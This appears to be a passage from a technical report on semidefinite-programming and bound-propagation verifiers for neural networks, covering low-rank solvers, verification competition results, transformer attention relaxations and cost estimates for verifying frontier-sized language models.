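1. Hold p and β fixed and reduce L with a gradient-based method.
2. Estimate the smallest eigenvalue of S, the cost matrix minus the constraint matrices weighted by the updated multipliers. If it is clearly negative, use its eigenvector to add a column to U.
3. Add β times the remaining violation to the multipliers, and raise β if necessary.
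4. Stop once the violation, the gap between the primal and dual values, and the size of any negative eigenvalue are all small.

The solvers differ mainly in the second step. In cuHALLaR, a Frank–Wolfe step mixes the current matrix with a rank-one matrix built from the eigenvector, which requires a known upper limit on the sum of the diagonal entries. HALLaR+ removes that requirement by scaling the two matrices independently. ALORA adds several eigenvectors at once and solves a small SDP to decide how much of each to use. CARDAL adjusts the multipliers at a fixed rank before it tests the eigenvalue. Unlike the others, cuLoRADS uses a heuristic to raise the rank. Its second phase also replaces UUᵀ with UVᵀ, penalizes the difference between U and V, and improves them in turn.

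The first step is a nonconvex problem, so it can fail. Ding and colleagues prove that gradient descent solves it quickly if the factor and the multipliers both start close to the optimum and the SDP is well behaved. They also construct SDPs with rank-one solutions for which the step has spurious minima of any rank below the number of rows. In one construction, the spurious minimum satisfies every constraint exactly, so updating the multipliers changes nothing and only the eigenvalue test can move the solver away from it.

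The earlier solver SketchyCGAL avoids the nonconvex problem by using a conditional-gradient method. Each iteration finds one eigenvector v and moves X a little toward a multiple of vvᵀ. Every iteration can raise the rank of X, so the solver stores a sketch of X rather than X itself. The sketch is the product of X with a thin random matrix, and the solver reconstructs a low-rank approximation from it at the end. Li and colleagues note that such methods converge slowly, with an error that shrinks more slowly than a geometric sequence.

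### Small problems that take longer than large ones

The size of an SDP does not reliably predict how hard it is for these solvers. HALLaR+ took 44 seconds on the stable set problem with 8.4 million rows, which has a highly symmetric Hamming graph and a solution of rank 2. On G58, a benchmark graph with only 5,000 vertices, it needed rank 127 and took 381 seconds, almost nine times as long.

A solver that excels on one class of problem can also fail on another. Aguirre and colleagues ran several solvers on 81 quadratic assignment relaxations, some with only 144 rows. HALLaR+ solved 80, the interior-point solver CSDP solved 56, and cuLoRADS solved one. Hans Mittelmann's public benchmark of 75 sparse SDPs applies the same accuracy test to every solver. CARDAL passes it on 65 problems and cuLoRADS on 56, while the CPU-based interior-point solvers COPT and MOSEK pass on 70 and 66. We can therefore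 infer little from the record sizes about a new class of problem until somebody compares its structure with that of the benchmarks.

### How verification SDPs differ

The next table compares two of the benchmark problems with the verification SDP (n = 984) for a digit classifier that has two layers of 100 neurons.

| | Max-Cut | Matrix completion | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix entries per constraint | 1 | 1 | Up to 786 |
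| Constraints per row | 1 | 40 to 131 in the largest runs | 0.6 |
| Inequalities | None | None | 401 of 602 constraints |
| Rank of the solution | Varies with the graph | Set by the generator, usually 2 to 5 | At most 10 in experiments |
| Optimum compared with the diagonal sum | Grows with it | Exactly half of it | Need not grow with it |

**Sparsity.** The largest Max-Cut graph in the CARDAL experiments has about three edges per vertex, whereas the classifier has about 90 weights per row of its matrix. Dense data requires more computation per step but is not a fundamental obstacle. cuHALLaR accepts routines that multiply by the matrices instead of the explicit matrices, and it solved phase retrieval problems with fully dense data this way. A verifier could write these routines as forward and backward passes through the network. One gradient step would then take roughly as much computation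 as r passes in each direction, where r is the rank.

Verification has few constraints per row, but they are less regular than those of Max-Cut. A Max-Cut constraint fixes the length of one vector, so its gradient never vanishes on the feasible set. The ReLU constraints are not regular at any point that corresponds to an actual run of the network, and neurons that are always off can leave the problem without optimal multipliers. The convergence theorem for HALLaR+ assumes that such multipliers exist, so it would not cover these networks. In practice, the multipliers or the penalty would probably keep growing. Li and colleagues saw a related difficulty on their chemistry problems, where they timed the solver only up to a loose checkpoint because the final phase, with high penalties, was long.

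HALLaR+ accepts only equations, and Aguirre and colleagues leave inequalities to future work. For the standard relaxation, a simple workaround is to turn each inequality into an equation by adding a slack variable. The slack variable can be an extra diagonal entry of the matrix, since a matrix without negative eigenvalues has no negative diagonal entries. The other entries in the new row appear in no constraint, so they don't restrict the solution. For the classifier, this raises the number of matrix rows from 985 to 1,386. CARDAL handles slack variables directly, as blocks with a single entry. Neither approach suits the doubly non-negative relaxation, which would need more than 40,000 slack variables even for the toy network that exhausted a direct solver's memory.

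**Rank.** The matrix completion problems have low-rank solutions because their generator starts from a low-rank table. Verification problems have no such guarantee, although an exact relaxation has a rank-one solution. Chiu and Zhang never needed a rank above 10, but their networks had at most 900 ReLUs. SDP-FO never forms the matrix, so its runs on CNN-A and CNN-B don't show the solution's rank. The quadratic assignment problems are an unfavorable case, because with 10,100 constraints HALLaR+ finished at ranks of 141 to 143, right at the Barvinok–Pataki threshold.

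Lu and Yang note that deep learning routinely trains models with trillions of parameters while linear programming solvers on ordinary processors struggle with billions of variables, but that "solving" means different levels of accuracy in the two fields. Comparing Max-Cut with verification calls for similar caution. In Max-Cut, the optimum grows along with the sum of the diagonal entries, so a small relative error stays small. In verification, the correction to the bound multiplies any negative eigenvalue by the diagonal sum. That sum grows with the network, while the margin may stay near 1.

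Suppose the primal and dual values are both near 1 and the squared activations average 1. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, HALLaR+ may stop with an eigenvalue of −3 × 10⁻⁵. The bound then loosens by 0.3 for a network with 10,000 activations and by 30 for one with a million. Limiting this to 0.1 for the larger network requires a tolerance 300 times tighter. The proved limit on the number of eigenvector computations grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so it would rise by a factor of about 90,000. Solvers usually need far fewer computations than such limits allow, but Aguirre and colleagues expected cuHALLaR to help less on problems that need extremely high precision.

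A verifier needs only a positive dual bound, so it can ignore the part of the stopping test that measures constraint violations.

### The closest benchmark

The vehicle-landing problem resembles verification more than Max-Cut does. It plans a trajectory in stages, each with one 190-row block and about ten smaller blocks. Equations force neighboring stages to agree. The layer-by-layer relaxation of Batten and colleagues has the same chain structure, with layers in place of stages.

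CARDAL solved the problem with 150 stages in 686 seconds on four processors and 1,798 seconds on one. MOSEK solved versions with up to 50 stages, the largest in 2,401 seconds, and cuLoRADS solved none. These results are encouraging for deep networks, because adding stages corresponds to adding layers. They are less informative about wide networks, because every block had 190 rows, which corresponds to two layers of about 95 neurons each. CARDAL's solving time also grew faster than the problem, tripling on four processors between 100 and 150 stages.

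### Which solvers return a valid bound

Only cuHALLaR is designed to keep its multipliers valid throughout. It has a separate multiplier for its limit on the diagonal sum, and sets it just high enough to cancel the most negative eigenvalue. The dual value after each multiplier update is therefore a lower bound, apart from numerical error in the eigenvalue. Chiu and Zhang apply the same correction at the end of their method.

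ALORA, CARDAL and HALLaR+ stop once the eigenvalue is only slightly negative, so their dual values are approximate. The same is true of cuLoRADS. By its own stopping rule, it solved 68 of Mittelmann's problems, but only 56 passed the common accuracy test. CARDAL's timings on large Max-Cut and chemistry problems are even weaker evidence, because the checkpoint for them includes no eigenvalue test.

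A verifier can easily repair this by taking the multipliers from any of these solvers and applying the same correction, although it needs one reliable eigenvalue calculation at the end, as SDP-FO does.

### A test on real networks

The papers on cuHALLaR, ALORA, CARDAL and HALLaR+ report no runs on neural network verification, so the argument that their results would carry over rests on comparing the structure of the problems. A direct test would take fairly few resources. CNN-A and CNN-B are the natural networks to use, because SDP-FO left a gap of 31 points on CNN-B and nobody knows how much of it came from the solver. CARDAL or HALLaR+, with slack variables for the inequalities, could run on the same images and activation ranges as SDP-FO.

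Each run would produce an objective value from the factor and a corrected dual bound. If the factor nearly satisfies the constraints, the optimum of the relaxation lies approximately between the two. When the two values agree, the optimum is known, and any failure to prove a robust image is due to the relaxation. Branch and bound has already shown that about 20 of the 31 points on CNN-B were provable. If the converged SDP proved most of those images robust, SDP-FO's optimizer was the main problem, and better solvers would be worth building. If it proved few, faster solvers for the same relaxation would not help.

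The runs should also record the rank and the largest multiplier as the networks grow. If the rank stays near 10 from 1,000 to 20,000 activations, that would support the hope that memory grows only linearly with network size, but growth in proportion to √n would not. Repeating the runs on digit classifiers with two to sixteen layers of equal width would test whether the multipliers grow without limit, as theory predicts when the feasible set has no interior.

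## Experiments on transformers and on the largest networks verified

Bound propagation with branch and bound has handled networks with far more than the 20,000 activations that full SDP verifiers have reached. The annual verification competition is the best record of how far it has scaled. In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on up to 3,373 problems, using cloud machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 (94%) with a proof or a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108, and PyRAT settled 2,679. No tool's description mentions a semidefinite relaxation.

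α,β-CROWN also won every competition from 2021 to 2024, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. PyRAT, which came second in 2024, represents sets of activations by zonotopes, which are boxes sheared and projected by linear maps.

### The largest benchmarks

The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on a selection of the competition's larger networks, and on its vision transformers for comparison.

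| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photo classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generators with a discriminator | Up to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Two-level lattice networks | Up to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | Up to 37 million | Up to 308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
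| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition by parameters. Its standard layer sizes give about 13.6 million ReLUs, so n is nearly 700 times as large as for CNN-B, the larger network that SDP-FO verified. However, the properties allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to every pixel. The first layer has 64 filters with 3 × 3 windows, so changing one pixel affects at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million activations. The affected area grows in later layers, but most activations in the early layers stay constant and need no relaxation. Verifying VGG-16 against changes to one pixel can therefore be easier than verifying a much smaller network against changes to every pixel.

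The networks in the next three rows are also easier to verify than you would expect from their parameter counts, because few of their inputs vary. If only two inputs vary, a verifier can cut each one's range into 100 pieces and bound the resulting 10,000 boxes separately. But halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so a verifier has to split on activations instead.

The residual networks better indicate what the tools can do when every pixel may change. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these benchmarks, removed images that plain CROWN could verify, so the share of undecided cases would be lower on an unfiltered test set. But the networks were trained with CROWN bounds, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary networks of the same size.

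*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the networks used in the competition grew every year from 2020 to 2022. The competition added VGG-16 in 2022, and it was still the largest network four years later.

### A billion weights in memory

Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with about 1.07 billion weights, nearly eight times as many as VGG-16. The network has 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. CROWN needed 26.8 gigabytes on one graphics processor, or 13.5 gigabytes on each of two with the matrices divided between them. The run tested memory use and did not attempt to prove a useful property. Using only one hidden layer also avoided the main source of looseness in bound propagation, since interval arithmetic gives exact ranges for the first hidden layer when the input set is a box.

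Spreading a deeper network over several processors is harder. The method that halved the memory splits both the weights and the computation, and it falls back on interval arithmetic for some of the activation ranges. On a six-layer digit-recognition network, its bounds differed from ordinary CROWN's by almost 800. A second method splits only the stored weights and reassembles each layer's matrix when CROWN needs it. Its bounds were identical to ordinary CROWN's, but it cut peak memory by only 34–39% on wide networks. In branch and bound, the slopes α that the verifier tunes for each neuron took up most of the memory, so splitting the weights does not remove the bottleneck.

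These networks overlap with early language models in parameter count. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16. But language models are transformers, and the competition's transformers have about 1,800 times fewer parameters than VGG-16.

### What a transformer adds

A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding, and updates these lists layer by layer. In each attention head, the token being updated supplies a query q, and every token j it can attend to supplies a key k_j and a value v_j. With d numbers in each query and key, the head computes

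s_j = q·k_j/√d,

a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n)),

output = a_1v_1 + … + a_nv_n.

The first line scores how relevant each token is. The second, softmax, turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1, and the third uses these weights to average the values. Layer normalization, applied before or after these steps, subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation.

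In attention, both factors of the products q·k_j and a_jv_j vary with the input, whereas every multiplication in a ReLU network has a fixed weight as one factor. Bounding these products requires a new kind of relaxation, as does bounding the exponential, the divisions and the square root in the standard deviation.

| Operation | Linear bounds | Can an SDP express it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Product xy | Planes through the corners of the range | Yes, xy is an entry of the matrix |
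| Exponential | A chord above and a tangent below | No |
| Division by the sum T of the exponentials | Chord and tangent for 1/T, then a product | Yes, as a_jT = e^(s_j) once the exponential has its own variable |
| Division by the standard deviation σ | Bounds for the squares, the root and 1/σ, then a product | Yes, as two quadratic equations |

For the last row, let μ be the mean of the d numbers x_i that represent a token, and y_i the normalized values before the learned scaling. The equations are σ² = (1/d)Σ(x_i − μ)² + ε and y_iσ = x_i − μ, where σ > 0 and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. The SDP can include both equations, but allowing its matrix to have a higher rank still leaves a gap. Language models also tend to replace the ReLU with smooth activations such as GELU, which are not quadratic either.

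The planes for a product come from multiplying range constraints. If x lies in [l, u] and y lies in [m, v], then (u − x)(y − m) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

xy ≤ uy + mx − um.

Three similar products give another upper bound and two lower bounds, and the four bounds together are called McCormick planes. When x and y both range over [−1, 1], the first upper bound is 1 + y − x. At x = y = 0 this bound is 1, while the true product is 0. In *GEAR*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose between the planes according to their values on the current box. Their solver for general nonlinear problems accepts a looser bound than an LP with all four planes would give, so that it can bound thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. They expect this trade to help on problems of low and moderate dimension, but not on large structured models.

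### Why the products are costly

An attention score is a sum of many products, and bounding each product separately ignores the fact that they can't all reach their maximum at once. Suppose the changes to a query and a key are vectors with 64 entries, as in GPT-2's heads, and each vector has length at most ρ. Their dot product is at most ρ². But any single entry of either vector can reach ρ, so linear bounds must allow ρ² for each of the 64 products, or 64ρ² in total.

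The SDP avoids this loss because it limits the sum of the squares in each vector to ρ² and requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the dot product to ρ². As with ReLU networks, the advantage depends on the shape of the input set. If the entries could vary independently in a box, the dot product could reach 64 times the square of the largest entry, and linear bounds on it would be tight.

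Ataei (2026) proves a general form of this result in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*. Bounding a network one operation at a time counts the worst case of each second-order term separately, even when no single input attains them all. Tuning the slopes cannot remove the resulting excess in the bound in a single layer. For the variance inside GPT-2's layer normalization, which squares 768 numbers, the excess is a factor of 767.

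To handle the exponential, Ataei adds exponential cones to the SDP. These are convex sets that can represent the condition a ≥ eᵗ exactly, where a is an attention weight and t stands for its logarithm. Some interior-point solvers support them. The upper bound on a is still a chord of the exponential. If t can vary by w, the chord exceeds the exponential by at most about w²/8 times the largest possible weight, so halving the range cuts this error to a quarter.

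Handling the exponential perfectly would still leave a hard problem. Ataei proves that finding an attention head's worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens if the query varies and the tokens lie in boxes. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case takes polynomial time to compute for boxes and ellipsoids. The hardness therefore comes from the products between the query and the keys, not from softmax.

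### From sentiment classifiers to vision transformers

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first robustness verifier for transformers. The verifier bounds every operation by linear functions. In the attention layers, it carries these functions forward from the input, which takes less computation than substituting backwards from each score. Elsewhere it uses the backward method, which gives tighter bounds. Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested the verifier on sentiment classification, in which a model labels a sentence as positive or negative.

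Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) replaced the linear bounds with zonotopes in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*. A zonotope represents each activation as a center plus a weighted sum of shared error terms, which preserves some of the dependence between activations. The number of error terms grows with each operation, so the method merges the less important ones. The method also uses the fact that attention weights sum to 1. It certified radii that were on average 28 times as large as those of earlier methods. However, Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, consider ordinary zonotopes not expressive enough to handle softmax precisely.

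*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) bounds softmax as a single operation, which avoids adding up separate errors for the exponential and the division. For networks with attention, it still relies on bound propagation because the products in attention are "non-trivial to encode as convex optimization problems".

GenBaB, by Shi, Jin and colleagues, next extended α,β-CROWN's branch and bound from ReLUs to general nonlinear operations by splitting the range of an operation's input. For a product, halving one factor's range halves the error at the center of the box. The competition's ViT benchmark came from this work. It contains two vision transformers, one with two layers and one with three, and allows each pixel of a CIFAR-10 photo to change by up to 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties within 100 seconds each, Vibecheck 111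 and PyRAT 70.

These figures come from a benchmark that excludes images for which a CROWN-like method could easily find a proof, which makes it harder than a random sample. However, the models use batch normalization instead of layer normalization, which makes them easier to verify than a standard transformer. Batch normalization divides by constants fixed during training, so at test time it is linear and needs no relaxation.

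Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties, but this is weak evidence that the benchmark is solved. The selection also excluded images for which an attack had succeeded, so a tool that returned "proved" every time would probably have gotten the same score. Ladner and colleagues counted ten of ACT's results on other benchmarks as incorrect, and ACT settled only a quarter of the problems on the CIFAR-100 residual networks.

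*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as "still at a very early stage" compared with simpler architectures. The competition's models support that view. They classify only about 60% of unaltered photos correctly, so they are far from useful vision models, let alone language models.

### Single heads of GPT-2

Experiments on pretrained language models have nevertheless begun. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to extend findings about a model's inner workings from a single input to every input in a small neighborhood around it. It represents sets with polynomials, which suit the products in attention, and adds independent error terms for non-polynomial operations. Its experiments use models ranging from a synthetic transformer with 1,218 parameters to BERT-tiny and GPT-2 small.

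Ataei ran the most detailed test of a semidefinite relaxation on a language model. The test covers all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. Each token vector in a head's input can move within a ball whose radius is a small percentage of the vector's length, and the relaxation bounds the head's output in a chosen direction. The gap in the next table is the median distance between this bound and the best value found by a local search, as a share of how far the output can move.

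| Radius, as a share of token length | Median gap | Heads with a gap of at most 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 100% |
| 0.2% | 1.9% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 88% |
| 1% | 13.5% | 37% |
| 2% | 21.2% | 24% |

The last column counts each head separately for each prompt and token position. The first three rows cover heads that read 5 tokens, and the last two also include heads that read 9 and 13.

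The relaxation was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, usually by a factor of 4 to 20. It loosens quickly as the radius grows because GPT-2's attention is sensitive. At a radius of 1%, the upper limit on a head's most uncertain attention weight was typically 14 times the lower limit. On one prompt, splitting the range of the scores, with 24 SDPs per head, reduced the median gap at that radius from 8.7% to 2.0%.

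The matrix has about 193 rows per token, even after Ataei removed the directions that have no effect on a head. MOSEK's solving time grew roughly with the cube of the matrix size, from a median of 22 seconds for 5 tokens to 115 seconds for 9 and 382 seconds for 13. At that rate, one head with GPT-2's full context of 1,024 tokens would take about six years. A weaker version splits the matrix into one block per token, each with at most 386 rows, so the problem's size would grow only linearly with the number of tokens. Ataei proves that this version keeps the same guaranteed order of accuracy but did not measure how much looser it is in practice.

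These bounds apply to individual parts of a network. A proof about GPT-2's next token would have to carry the set of possible outputs from block to block through all 12 blocks, including layer normalization and GELU. Each block sums the outputs of its 12 attention heads, so their errors add up before the next block amplifies them. No comparable SDP result exists for a whole language model.

### What the specifications cover

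*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* calls boxes in embedding space the standard way to describe allowed changes in transformer verification. Boxes are convenient because every verifier accepts them. Chiu and colleagues give a better reason to use balls, which is that distances in a model's internal representations can correspond to changes in meaning, and pixel-by-pixel limits capture those changes badly.

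For text, however, most points in such a set don't correspond to any sentence. A user can type only whole tokens, and the embeddings of two different words are usually much farther apart than 1% of their length. A ball of that size around one word therefore normally contains no other word, so a proof about the ball covers no other prompt. Such proofs are more relevant to rounding errors, or to models that also take images or sound, which can change by small amounts.

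Word substitutions come closer to what users can do. The specification lists allowed replacements for each word, such as synonyms, and requires the label to stay the same for every combination. With 20 words and ten options each, there are 10²⁰ sentences. For a single attention head, Ataei shows that the exact worst case is still easy to find. Fix the query and let h_j be the value of token j in the chosen direction. The output can reach some level c exactly when the allowed words can make

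Σ e^(s_j)(h_j − c) ≥ 0.

Each term depends on only one word, so the best option at each position can be chosen separately, which takes 200 evaluations instead of 10²⁰. Repeating this for different values of c finds the maximum, and trying each possible query word covers a varying query. The shortcut fails in the next layer, where each token's representation already depends on the choices at other positions.

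The competition's safeNLP benchmark takes a third approach, on a subject closer to AI safety. One of its two datasets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other contains medical queries. For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains a language model's embeddings of generated paraphrases. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

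α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 properties and refuting 662. A counterexample may be a point that matches no real sentence, so the 662 failures do not show that users could fool the classifier that often. The proofs have the opposite weakness, because an unforeseen paraphrase may fall outside the box. They also cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produces the embeddings.

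For a frontier model, people would want to verify much broader properties, such as that no prompt gets it to help someone build a biological weapon. The input set would be every prompt up to some length. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. The output is a whole response, and each generated token becomes part of the next input, so the verifier would have to follow the model through many steps.

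Logic can express some properties of a language model's responses. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) builds on PCTL, a logic for probabilities over sequences of events. Such a logic could express that a certain word has less than a 1% probability of appearing within the next ten tokens. But a harmful answer need not contain any particular word, so defining harm is still the hard part.

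### Formal proof as a route to safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. Proof is appealing because a capable system may meet dangerous situations only after deployment, and a proof would cover even those that nobody thought to test, as long as the model includes them.

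Small controllers already fit this description. The competition's cersyve benchmark tests, over the entire range of states, whether a controlled system that starts in a safe state always stays safe. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, on networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. It also settled all 80 in a benchmark on the stability of a simulated quadrotor drone. These properties are much closer to what an engineer wants to know than robustness to a changed pixel, and the networks are tens of thousands of times smaller than VGG-16.

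Skeptics object to the first two components. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the threats people worry about most involve parts of the world too complex to model accurately enough for a proof. The drone benchmark has a small version of this problem because it uses a neural network to approximate the drone's motion. The proof covers only that approximation, so a real drone may move differently. A language model that talks to millions of people has no equations of motion to approximate.

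The specification is no easier to supply. Bollig's point about pictures of dogs applies even more strongly to harm and deception, because they depend on context and people disagree about what counts as either. One option is to train a second network to judge responses and to prove that the first never produces a response the second rejects. This turns a vague requirement into a mathematical one, and a relaxation could in principle handle the two networks together. But the proof would depend on the second network's judgments, so any harmful or deceptive response it wrongly accepted would count as safe.

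## Cost and tightness projected to frontier-sized models

Full SDP verifiers have handled networks with at most about 20,000 activations. A frontier model has billions when processing a prompt of ordinary length. The estimates below are this report's own calculations, based on the published layer sizes of two open-weight models and the complexity formulas and measurements of existing verifiers. They assume that solvers need no more iterations on large problems than on small ones, so the times are optimistic.

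### Counting activations

*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a mixture-of-experts language model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Almost every layer contains 384 small networks called experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token. Another expert runs for every token. The model therefore uses only 32.6 billion parameters per token.

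Kimi K2's successor, Kimi K3, was released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists its layer sizes. The table includes one variable for each neuron in an active expert, each normalized value and each value that an attention head outputs. The count for Kimi K2 is based on an assumed 128 values per head, the same as in Kimi K3.

| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
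|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Active expert neurons per layer | 9 × 2,048 = 18,432 | 18 × 3,072 = 55,296 |
| Normalized values per layer | 2 × 7,168 = 14,336 | 2 × 7,168 = 14,336 |
| Attention outputs per layer | 64 × 128 = 8,192 | 96 × 128 = 12,288 |
| Total per token, all layers | 2.5 million | 7.6 million |
| Total for 1,000 tokens | 2.5 billion | 7.6 billion |
| Attention scores for 1,000 tokens | 2.0 billion | 1.2 billion |
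| Total for 1,000 tokens with every expert | 49 billion | 256 billion |

Kimi K2 has five million times as many parameters as CNN-A, the smaller of SDP-FO's two convolutional networks, but only 250 times as many activations for a single token. The prompt accounts for most of n.

These totals are low estimates, because gated neurons need extra variables. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) defines a neuron in Kimi K3 as the product of two smooth functions, each with a different input. A relaxation needs one variable for each function and one for their product, which raises the total to about 18 million variables per token.

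The number of attention scores grows with the square of the prompt length, since each token has a score for itself and every earlier token. In Kimi K2, 1,000 tokens make 500,500 pairs, and each of the 3,904 heads scores every pair. Kimi K3 computes such scores in only 24 of its layers, but at its full context of 1,048,576 tokens, those layers would produce about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ scores, 160 times the number of other activations in the table.

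The remaining 69 layers of Kimi K3 use linear attention, which replaces the scores with a running table of 128 × 128 numbers per head. This makes the model faster to run, but not necessarily easier to verify. Each new token multiplies the table by values that depend on the input, so a relaxation that tracked every entry would need another 109 million variables per token.

The table's last row applies when different inputs in the set can be routed to different experts. The relaxation then has to include every expert that some input might select. In the worst case this means all of them, which multiplies n by about 20 for Kimi K2 and 34 for Kimi K3. Routing also makes the network discontinuous, because when two experts are nearly tied, a tiny change in the input can replace one with the other and make the output jump.

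### How fast the models are growing

Parameter counts have grown slowly in recent years. Stanford HAI's AI Index chapter *Research and Development* (2026) finds that reported counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years. The consultancy Omdia estimates that the largest models have grown by about 5% a year since 2021, according to Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up*. Kimi K3, however, is well above that trend.

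The parameter counts for closed models are guesses, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish them. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) estimates them from how many obscure facts a model can recall, reasoning that a fact that can't be derived must take up space in the weights. The 90% interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it. An early version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, according to the critique *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*.

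If a developer scales depth and width together, parameters grow with the cube of the scale and activations with only the square, which limits how much this uncertainty matters for verification. A model with three times the parameters then has about twice the activations, the same increase as from doubling the length of the prompt.

### Memory

A round case makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Take 100 layers, 50,000 activations per layer and token, and 1,000 tokens. This gives

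n = 100 × 50,000 × 1,000 = 5 × 10⁹,

which lies between the two Kimi models if routing is fixed and attention scores are left out. At 4 bytes per number, the main objects in an SDP solver take up the following space.

| Object | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Dense matrix | n² = 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 100 exabytes |
| Factor at the guaranteed rank | n√(2n) = 5 × 10¹⁴ | 2 petabytes |
| 200 Lanczos vectors | 200n = 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
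| Rank-10 factor | 10n = 5 × 10¹⁰ | 200 gigabytes |

The second row assumes about one constraint per activation, which makes the guaranteed rank 100,000. The standard relaxation has up to four, which would double the rank and the memory.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis. If these were H200s with 141 gigabytes each, 64 of them would hold about 9 terabytes. The dense matrix would not fit in that memory, and neither would a factor large enough for the convergence theorems to apply. The rank-10 factor and the Lanczos vectors that SDP-FO needs would fit easily. Chiu and Zhang established that rank 10 is enough for networks with at most 900 ReLUs, but it is unknown whether it would be enough for a frontier-sized model.

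### Time

SDP-FO's running time is the number of gradient steps, times the Lanczos steps per gradient step, times the time per Lanczos step. Dathathri and colleagues allowed up to 150,000 gradient steps for photo classifiers, each with about 200 Lanczos steps, or up to about 3 × 10⁷ Lanczos steps in total.

For Kimi K2 with fixed routing, a forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter and token, or 6.5 × 10¹³ for 1,000 tokens. A backward pass to the activations takes as many again. A Lanczos step takes about twice as much as both together, or 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations. One verification problem therefore takes

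3 × 10⁷ × 2.6 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8 × 10²¹ operations.

One verification problem would take about 0.3% of the compute used to train Kimi K2. Training on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. Sixty-four processors, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would finish the problem in three and a half days. If the router could select any expert, the problem would take 32 times as much computation.

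Computing the activation ranges would take longer than solving the SDP. CROWN runs one backward substitution from each neuron through the earlier layers and tokens, which on average make up about a quarter of the full computation. For 2.5 billion activations, that comes to 4 × 10²² operations, five times the solver's total. Interval arithmetic needs only about one pass through the network, but its wider ranges weaken the relaxation.

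The number of problems is a bigger difficulty. With a vocabulary the size of Kimi K3's (163,840 tokens), proving that one particular token stays the model's top choice takes 163,839 comparisons for one set of inputs around one prompt. Those comparisons would take about 400 times the compute that trained Kimi K2. A combined SDP like that of Boyer and colleagues might reduce this greatly, but they tested theirs on at most 100 labels. No comparable method would reduce the number of prompts, which is astronomically large even for prompts of 20 tokens.

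### Precision

SDP-FO corrects its bound by about n/2 times any error in the smallest eigenvalue. To keep the correction below a margin of 1 in the round case, the error δ must satisfy

δ < 2/n = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Chiu and Zhang's correction, which uses the limit R² on the sum of the diagonal entries, gives a similar figure. If the squared activations average 1, R² is at least 5 × 10⁹ and the eigenvalue can be no lower than −2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

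Single-precision arithmetic rounds numbers near 1 by up to 6 × 10⁻⁸, about 150 times the permitted error, even before errors accumulate over long sums. Double precision rounds by about 10⁻¹⁶, which is precise enough in principle. But an H200's peak rate in double precision is about a fifteenth of its 16-bit rate, so running the whole solver in double precision would take more than seven weeks instead of three and a half days. A solver could search in low precision and switch to double only near the end, but it would still have to find multipliers good enough to bring the eigenvalue that close to zero. For CNN-A, the Lanczos estimate was off by about 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 75,000 times the permitted error.

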